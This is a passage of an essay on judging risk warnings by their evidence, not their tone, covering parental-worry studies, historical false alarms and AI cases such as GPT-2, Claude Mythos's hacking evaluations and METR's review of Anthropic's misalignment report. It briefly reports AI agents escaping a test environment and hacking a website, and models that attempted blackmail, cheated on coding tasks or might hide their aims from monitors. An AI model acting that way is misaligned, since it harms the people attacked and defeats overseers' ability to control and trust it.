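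The researchers then adjusted for the child's age, urgency on arrival, vital signs and other variables. A parent's worry was still associated with 1.72 times the odds of intensive care (interval 1.40 to 2.11), down from 4.04 before the adjustment. Abnormal vital signs had weaker associations, at 1.12 to 1.26 times the odds. Someone who has read the chart still learns something from the parent's worry, though less than someone who hasn't. After the adjustment, the researchers detected no link between worry and death, but deaths were too rare for a clear answer.

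Hospital practice may explain some of the association. Staff probably took vital signs more often from sicker children, which gave those parents more chances to report worry. Reports of worry also led staff to call for a review, which may have made doctors quicker to move a child to intensive care. Staff recorded answers in only a third of eligible visits. Where a child had both a worried parent and an abnormal vital sign, the worry came first in only about 19% of cases, by a median of about seven hours.

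The Melbourne data contain no information about tone. Staff recorded yes or no, so a parent who answered quietly counted the same as one in tears. Monash Health's *Trust the parents* explains that staff used to rely on parents to speak up and now have to ask them. Staff who wait for parents to speak up would hear mainly from those who are confident or insistent, and that confidence may have nothing to do with how ill the child is. Asking every parent the same question let the researchers measure worry separately from how parents expressed it.

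The wording of the question also matters. Almost every parent in an emergency department is worried, so doctors can't use worry in general to distinguish one child from another. The Melbourne doctors worked with parents to write a question about whether the child was getting worse. In Riga, researchers asked whether the illness seemed different from or worse than earlier ones. About two-thirds of parents said it did, and that answer had a ratio of only 1.4.

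| Sign | Chance of serious illness before | Likelihood ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, doctor uneasy about a child judged not seriously ill | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Riga, doctor feels the child is seriously ill | 28% | 3.1 | 55% |
| Riga, doctor feels reassured | 28% | 0.11 | 4% |
| Riga, parent says the illness is different | 28% | 1.4 | 36% |
| Melbourne, parent says the child is getting worse | 3% | about 2.6 | 7% |

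Little other research exists. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, a literature review, found that the Flemish study was the only one with original data on how accurately parents' worry identified sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In all three studies the worried person was looking at the child, so the results are a better guide to an engineer's worry about a system she is testing than to a commentator's worry about systems that don't exist yet.

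### Public warnings that proved true or false

Nobody keeps a register of public warnings and their outcomes, so researchers usually start from a list that someone made for another purpose. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used 31 controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected for a book published in 1977. Using evidence from the following generation, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings had been valid and 13 had not, according to a review in Resources of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

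Mazur also found that warnings were no more and no less likely to be valid if journalists or their sources had made unusual efforts to publicize them. This is the closest available test of whether alarm in public warnings predicts their truth, and the ratio was about 1. But 31 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If people had hyped 11 of the 18 valid warnings and 4 of the 13 mistaken ones, the ratio would be 2, and the difference would still not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Hype is also only a rough proxy for tone, since a newspaper can give a calm report a lot of space.

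The source of a warning was more useful. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more often valid in isolation than when the news was already full of health scares. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson was an exception to both. She wrote *Silent Spring*, her book warning about pesticides such as DDT, as a journalist and citizen, soon after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

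The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards and how governments responded to them. The first, from 2001, contained only cases in which early warnings were right and nobody acted on them. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had described as an overreaction. They sorted these cases as follows.

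| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, acrylamide |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Acting would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
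| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their list better supports the conclusion that people who dismiss warnings as scares are often wrong. At least 28 of these 88 dismissals concerned a real risk. The list can't show how often warnings are false, because it contains only warnings that somebody had already called false.

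The figure of four is also lower than most readers would expect, because Hansen and Tickner count a case only if a government regulated the risk and there is now "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. That definition suits their question of whether precaution leads to needless regulation. A listener who wants to know whether a warning is true would also count the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as a false alarm, although no government stopped the vaccinations. That claim did harm by lowering vaccination rates in Britain, which later began to recover. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently.

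The swine flu alarm of 1976 was calm in tone but false. In January, a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus was similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that one was due. Health officials took care to keep the media from presenting the outbreak as a "gloom and doom" story. Leading experts voted unanimously for a vaccination campaign, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

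The swine flu epidemic that officials feared in 1976 did not occur. Only about 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the program over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Some evidence had suggested that the virus was less dangerous than feared. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. One member of the advisory committee had also suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer.

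Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was plainly a mistake, given what people knew and how many might have died. The epidemic never came, which doesn't refute a warning that it might, but the experts may have presented a possibility as a near certainty.

### Scientists who understate

A calm tone can also mislead. *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, argues that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In its account, scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for dull ones, and they fear being accused of crying wolf more than the consequences of understating a risk.

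Their main evidence is a comparison of past forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what happened. In 2001 the panel predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice melted faster than the models had predicted. None of the panel's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Its temperature forecasts were roughly right, except for the first set, in 1990, which was too high.

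The panel's 2007 report shows how a careful process can lead to a low estimate. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models indicated, and the report's scientists had no reliable way to forecast changes in ice flow. They left such changes out, with a caveat, and projected 0.18 to 0.59 meters of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, some scientists estimated as much as two meters. Whatever the right figure turns out to be, a reader who took the published range as complete would have treated an unknown contribution as close to zero.

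Brysse and colleagues also describe a 2008 analysis in which the climatologist James Risbey examined alarming words in writing about climate change, including "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible". He compared each use with the finding it described and judged the words reasonable. This is one of the few direct comparisons of this kind, but it tested whether the words fitted the science of the time, not whether the predictions came true.

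The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was unconvinced by the paper. In *Science is the Shortcut* (2013), he counted eleven forecasts in it, of which five were accurate, five too low and one too high. If misses in either direction were equally likely, at least five of six would be too low about 11% of the time. The forecasts also overlap, since three of the eleven concern sea level. Pielke points out that the 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, and that someone could choose others, such as those on Himalayan glaciers or drought, to support the opposite conclusion. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, said in 2010 that the known mistakes in that report all seemed to overstate the impact of climate change.

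Both sides may be right about different parts of the report. Brysse and colleagues focused on physical forecasts such as sea level, while Watson discussed errors that exaggerated the effects of warming. Brysse and colleagues admit that their cases are a small share of all climate projections. That is too little evidence to justify raising every sober estimate, whether of sea level or of AI risk, by a standard amount, but it is reason to ask what a sober estimate leaves out because its writers couldn't quantify it.

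### A confident alarm that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich declared in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and the world's death rate fell as farmers adopted higher-yielding crops.

The economist Julian Simon thought people would keep finding substitutes and new supplies as resources became scarce. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals, worth $1,000 in total, and agreed that the loser would pay the difference in price after ten years, adjusted for inflation. Over the decade the world's population grew by about 800 million, but all five prices fell in real terms, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

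Ehrlich's tone and forecasts were both extreme, but his reasoning was a better clue to his error than his tone was. He gave too little weight to how farmers and miners would respond to scarcity, and critics could have pointed this out even if he had written calmly. His bet with Simon is weak evidence about the larger dispute because it concerned metals over a single decade. Ehrlich would have won the same bet easily in the 2000s, when metal prices soared. Simon was also cheerful and confident throughout, so anyone who takes confidence as a sign of error would have had to doubt both men.

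### What false alarms do to later warnings

Mazur argues that regulators lose credibility when a warning turns out to be false. Evidence from weather disasters is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that U.S. tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of past warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated.

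The two results are compatible. Many tornado warnings turn out to be false, and people get little time to decide. Hurricanes are rarer, and people can follow the forecast for days and see why it changed. That suggests a false alarm does less damage to trust when the audience can see that the warning was reasonable at the time, though neither study tested this directly.

False alarms can also discourage the people who raise them from giving further warnings. In February 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and announced that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. Late winter was warmer than they expected, so the clouds needed for the ozone-destroying reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial called the announcement "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no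 further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". As Brysse and colleagues observe, waiting for a complete story can mean warning people too late. In spring 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did have an ozone hole comparable to some over Antarctica.

Two scientists who had worked on ozone told Brysse that assessments of climate change played down the worst cases. One of them, Jonathan Shanklin, said that scientists' own best guesses for many scenarios were worse than the ones they published. If scientists often play down risks in this way, there will be fewer false alarms on record, and more dangers that nobody warned of in time, than if they said what they thought.

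### Which cases people remember

Mills and colleagues list four Australian children who died after hospital staff failed to respond adequately to a carer's concern. These deaths are a good reason to ask parents whether they are worried, but anyone judging from them alone would overestimate how often a worried parent is right. Coroners investigate deaths, so they don't see the far larger number of children whose parents worried and who recovered. In Melbourne, 93% of the children with a worried parent did not need intensive care.

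People remember public warnings selectively in a more complicated way. Suppose, for illustration, that experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true, and that 60% of the true warnings and 60% of the false ones sound alarmed. Tone is then no evidence of whether a warning is true. After a disaster, investigators search the files and find half of the true warnings, whether alarmed or calm. When nothing happens, critics recall one in twenty of the false warnings that sounded alarmed, because they make good stories, and nobody recalls the calm ones.

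| Warnings | Issued | Remembered |
|---|---|---|
| True and alarmed | 60 | 30 |
| True and calm | 40 | 20 |
| False and alarmed | 540 | 27 |
| False and calm | 360 | 0 |

Of the 77 remembered warnings, 50 are true, about 65%, although only 10% of all warnings are. All 20 of the calm warnings are true, whereas nearly half of the alarmed ones are false. A historian who worked only from famous cases would conclude that people should trust calm experts and distrust alarmed ones, but the whole pattern would come from which warnings people remember.

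The way cases are chosen affects how accurate warnings appear. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contains only ignored warnings, which makes those who warn appear always right, while a book of famous scares makes them appear always wrong. Mazur reduced this problem by using a list that Lawless had drawn up decades earlier, before evidence had settled many of the disputes. But Lawless had collected public controversies, so a warning that a scientist put in a memo and nobody argued about had little chance of being included.

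## AI warnings and reassurances checked against what happened

Four well-known claims about AI made between 2019 and 2026, three warnings and one reassurance, are too few to give a base rate, and people remember them partly because they caused arguments. But all four are in writing, so anyone can compare the exact claims with what other people later found.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company declined to release the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and published a much smaller version instead. It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

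OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model was mild in tone for such an unusual step. Its authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both later at Anthropic, called the decision an experiment, admitted they weren't sure it was right, and expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. They gave no probability, scale or date for the harms. OpenAI had something to gain, since withholding a model makes it sound powerful, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

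The evidence at the time was mostly samples of GPT-2's writing, hand-picked by OpenAI. On familiar topics the model produced reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The samples showed that a machine could write plausible prose, but not that spammers and propagandists were short of it. The digital rights group EFF thought the risks deserved debate but criticized OpenAI for "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

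OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 of the next size down. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing. The company added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its longer report, lists the lack of misuse and the beneficial uses people had found among the reasons for publishing the larger models.

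In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and was later a policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the launch.

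Events have not supported the warning if it meant that GPT-2 itself would do serious harm. The full model has been public since 2019, and Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train one like it for about $20. But the warning was right if it meant that models of this kind would make deception easier, since Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media. In an essay that Willison quotes, Clark similarly thought that well-founded forecasts of AI harm would come true eventually, but that people had "a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. A government needs to know all three when deciding whether to act.

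Altman judged the outcome rather than the decision to delay. If the authors had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, a nine-month delay might have been a sensible precaution, even though they would have expected no serious misuse 19 times out of 20.

### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic would give about 50 organizations access so that they could repair their software before other people had similar models.

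Anthropic's tone was far more urgent than OpenAI's had been in 2019. It called the model's abilities "a stark fact", warned that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe", and wrote that "we need to act now". It was also optimistic that the same abilities would eventually help defenders more than attackers. Altman, who runs a rival company, called this "fear-based marketing". Anthropic was giving up sales by restricting the model, though it planned to charge its partners after they had used their free credits, worth up to $100 million.

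Outsiders could check little at first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of several undisclosed findings. Each hash is a kind of fingerprint that would later let readers confirm that the document describing the finding existed in April and had not been altered.

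They did describe a few repaired flaws in detail. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. They also compared Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

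Critics complained that Anthropic hadn't published error rates. False alarms matter because a program could find every flaw by flagging every line of code. Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure doesn't show how many of the model's other findings were false alarms, because it measures agreement about severity and because Anthropic had sent its reviewers the findings that looked most severe rather than a random sample.

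The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. It reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

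In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A rival model had therefore matched the first version of Mythos on that attack within weeks.

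Later in May, Anthropic published error rates in an update on more than 1,000 open-source projects. More error rates followed as the software's maintainers gave their own opinions.

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers hired by Anthropic, April | 198 reports | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% |
| Mostly six outside security firms, May | 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% were high or critical |
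| Maintainers of the software, about September | Findings in Anthropic's public ledger that had both ratings | Maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical, and the model 91.5% |

The model seems to have raised few false alarms but tended to exaggerate the severity of flaws. The exaggeration looks larger when the judges had less connection to Anthropic, though maintainers might also underrate flaws in their own code.

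The last row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's later claim that 91.4% of findings were real. Anthropic's ledger listed 2,736 findings, of which Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and maintainers had fixed only 202. But withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implies were not real. Maintainers had yet to fix another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported to them, and their verdicts on those will be a much better test of the claim. Garrity's stronger complaint is that Anthropic's totals don't match, since its dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws and its ledger 202.

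In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier scornfully called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details.

Three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the public evidence on finding flaws and on exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack), two abilities that had been conflated in the argument. The research group combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

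The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the project had also paid for much more searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. Schneier was therefore right to question the evidence on finding flaws, but "just not true" was stronger than that evidence allowed. Epoch AI thought Mythos probably did have the advantage of raising fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

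Anthropic had also warned that attacks could become more frequent and destructive. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found little sign of this by the end of June. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers credited AI with finding, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, as in earlier years. VulnCheck judged AI's impact "real but modest" and concluded that people had overhyped it.

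These figures are weak evidence against the warning, because Anthropic had kept the model from the public and few attacks would have come from it however dangerous it was. Defenders would also have found and repaired some of the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project. Warnings that people act on are hard to judge for this reason, as the warning about GPT-2 was until November 2019.

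Anthropic has made one prediction that should be easier to check. On June 2, 2026, it forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that "many other AI companies" would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, a period that began on December 2, 2026. If those companies release the models without strong safeguards, the number of attacks will be much better evidence than it was in June. People may still disagree about how many companies count as "many" and which version of Mythos their models have to match.

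### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon published his warning on X on September 8, 2026, and it had more than 150 million views two days later. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its main passages. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Forlini thinks the warning's grave and very sure tone helped it spread. She also thinks people were more willing to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website of another AI company, Hugging Face.

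Coxon made one claim about what his colleagues believe and another about how their employers behave, and he implied that the danger is real. Insiders can confirm the first claim. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI systems behave as intended, reposted the message, called it correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That is one senior person's view, and it runs to 2036, while Coxon's deadline is 2030.

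The claim about the companies' conduct had less support. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and asked for specific instances of negligence. Ian Krietzberg, another journalist, pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't already public. Forlini wanted emails, examples of managers ignoring a warning, or a project that somebody could stop. A specific accusation is stronger evidence than a general one like "gambling with our lives," partly because it is riskier to make, since the company can more easily refute it if it is false.

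Coxon may have had no secret to reveal. Anthropic has written publicly about AI systems that improve themselves, and someone could think its published plan reckless without having seen any hidden wrongdoing. In that case, his evidence is an argument about the plan, which outsiders can assess as well as he can. Lorenz also objected that the post would frighten people and lead to "terrible policy", but that has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

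His warning went against his financial interests, contrary to the usual charge against people who warn about AI. Forlini cites an Axios report that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to sell stock to the public. This makes it much harder to believe that he was insincere, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. The only outcome so far is that nearly three months of the period have passed without a catastrophe, which would be likely even if he were right.

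### Anthropic's reassurance about misalignment

In a risk report, Anthropic calmly claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' *misalignment*, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion and was the main source of the evidence for it.

In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

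METR thus agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. An invented example shows how much the quality of the support matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, and that a company would publish a reassuring report in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the company's methods were good enough that it would publish an identically worded report in only 20% of cases where the risk is high, the report would lower the reader's probability to about 2%. If weaker methods led it to publish that report in 70% of high-risk cases, the probability would fall only to about 8%.

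METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's precautions stay as good as they were.

No catastrophe had followed by early December 2026, as both Anthropic and METR expected. Someone who put the risk at 5% a year would also have expected this, so the outcome can't yet show whose estimate was better.

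### Forecasts of AI progress

A set of scored forecasts, unlike a single case, can show which kinds of people tend to be right. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders came closest, and slightly overestimated it.

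Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that by July. Todd is more optimistic about AI progress than most people, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

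Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, even though they profit when people expect rapid progress. Superforecasters have the best general records, but those records were a poor guide here. The results cover only 18 months, and progress was fast throughout. The most bullish forecasters will look best in any such period, just as people who never predict disasters look best when none occur. Company leaders might do worst in a period when progress slowed.

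In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and subject experts about both catastrophe and progress. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams and won prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap barely narrowed.

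The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were less wrong about mathematics, but that doesn't show that they were probably right about extinction.

That doesn't follow, because a forecast of catastrophe has two parts. Let *C* stand for the arrival of AI that can outperform people at nearly everything, and *K* for a catastrophe that such AI causes. Then

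$$P(K) = P(C) \times P(K \mid C)$$

Two people might both think there is a 30% chance that such AI will arrive by 2045, but disagree about the chance of catastrophe if it does, with one putting it at 1% and the other at 30%. After several years of surprising progress, both raise their estimate of arrival to 90%. The first person's probability of catastrophe rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, and the second's from 9% to 27%. Both probabilities have tripled, so both people ought to be more worried than before, but the second still thinks catastrophe is 30 times as likely as the first does. The fast progress showed that both had been wrong about *C*, but gave neither a reason to change their view of what happens after such AI arrives.

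A 2026 update by the same institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, suggests that different timelines are not the main source of the disagreement. Participants forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If that panel is typical, superforecasters now expect such AI slightly sooner than experts do, so slower timelines can't explain why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction about an eighth of the probability that experts did. The comparison is rough because the panels were four years apart and may have included different kinds of experts.

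The record on capabilities is still relevant. Someone whose low estimate of catastrophe rested on slow progress should raise it. Fast progress may also leave less time to discover and fix dangerous behavior, which would increase the second part of the formula as well as the first. But company leaders include people who warn of catastrophe, such as Amodei, and people who dismiss it, such as Jensen Huang, so a good record on progress can't show which of them to believe about the danger.

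### Whether anything could prove the warnings wrong

Some people who expect powerful AI reject the idea that it will kill everyone. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. They responded with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They have a commercial interest in the dispute and write scornfully, calling the book's method closer to theology than science. But their argument is public, so readers can judge it on its merits.

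Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training AI with anything like today's methods will give it preferences very different from human ones, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill them as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that already exist, though they don't need to see an unfriendly superintelligence to be convinced. Millions of people use AI every day, and it rarely if ever plots against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because companies train models to act friendly whatever the models' underlying aims.

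Barnett and colleagues answer that one could also suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. This comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust the coworker because they have eaten thousands of colleagues' cookies without harm and know that poisoning is very rare, but they have no such record with systems more capable than people.

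The charge that a theory is unfalsifiable can be restated using likelihood ratios. In an invented example, a new model would behave well in ordinary use 90% of the time if Yudkowsky and Soares were right and 98% of the time if they were wrong. Good behavior then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.92, which lowers a 50% probability that they are right only to 48%. Bad behavior has a ratio of 5, which raises the same 50% to 83%. So it can be consistent to treat a model's misbehavior as important evidence and its friendliness as almost none, but it would be inconsistent to count the misbehavior and give the friendliness no weight at all.

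Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI misbehavior in their online appendix, such as models that attempted blackmail, models that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is rare and recognizably human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay answered that this hardly matters for safety, since people's preferences also differ and a single superintelligent person might be just as dangerous without being alien in any strong sense.

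Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced creatures with tastes nobody could have predicted, such as the human love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only the genome, which holds little of the information in a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of an AI model directly. They think training is more like a child learning from a culture. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it leaves open whether a more capable system will keep acting on what it learned in situations unlike its training.

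The most important disagreement is about whether people will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must solve the problem while AI is still weak, because they can't correct a system that is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp boundary between weak and strong AI. They say there are many levels of power between a helpless program and one that could conquer the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. As AI passes through those levels, they argue, people can see what goes wrong and fix it, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when its models became far easier to control.

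That reply depends on people noticing what goes wrong. In its review, METR was not confident that one leading company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Gradual progress gives people more opportunities to correct mistakes, but those opportunities would be much less useful if a system hid its aims until it was strong. Barnett and colleagues think there is no specific evidence that current models do this. But a version of the question they put to Yudkowsky and Soares also applies to their own optimism. If repeated testing and repair were not going to work, what would they expect to see before it was too late?

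Other commenters defended arguments that don't rest on observation. One wrote that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, skeptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This complaint is fair, because a skeptic who rejects theory for lack of experiments and then rejects experiments as unrealistic has ruled out all possible evidence. But theoretical arguments still need true premises, and experiments on existing systems can test the premises about how training shapes a model's aims. A commenter who hadn't read the book but had heard both authors on podcasts also wanted them to say more about evidence.

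One reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against predictions that very powerful AI will arrive soon. A bet like that could show who was right about how fast AI improves, but not about extinction, because no one would be alive to settle the bet if extinction happened.

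## Methods for judging a risk claim apart from its tone

Before people could argue about whether the GPT-2 warning had come true, they had to decide what OpenAI had claimed. A listener can do that work before anyone knows the outcome. One way is to take these steps in order:

1. Restate the claim in neutral words, without making it weaker or stronger.
2. Split it into premises.
3. Turn the premises that people can check into questions with dates and rules for settling them.
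4. Choose one or more comparison classes.
5. List the evidence that each side would expect to see.
6. Consider who is speaking and how they sound.

Judging the speaker comes last because a first impression affects how carefully people examine the evidence. In Ditto and Lopez's experiment, people who disliked a student stopped reading about him after a few cards. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but no one seems to have tested the whole sequence.

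An alarming example is the claim that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", which appeared in the warnings that Hou and colleagues gave to some of their participants. A soothing example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it".

### Restating the claim

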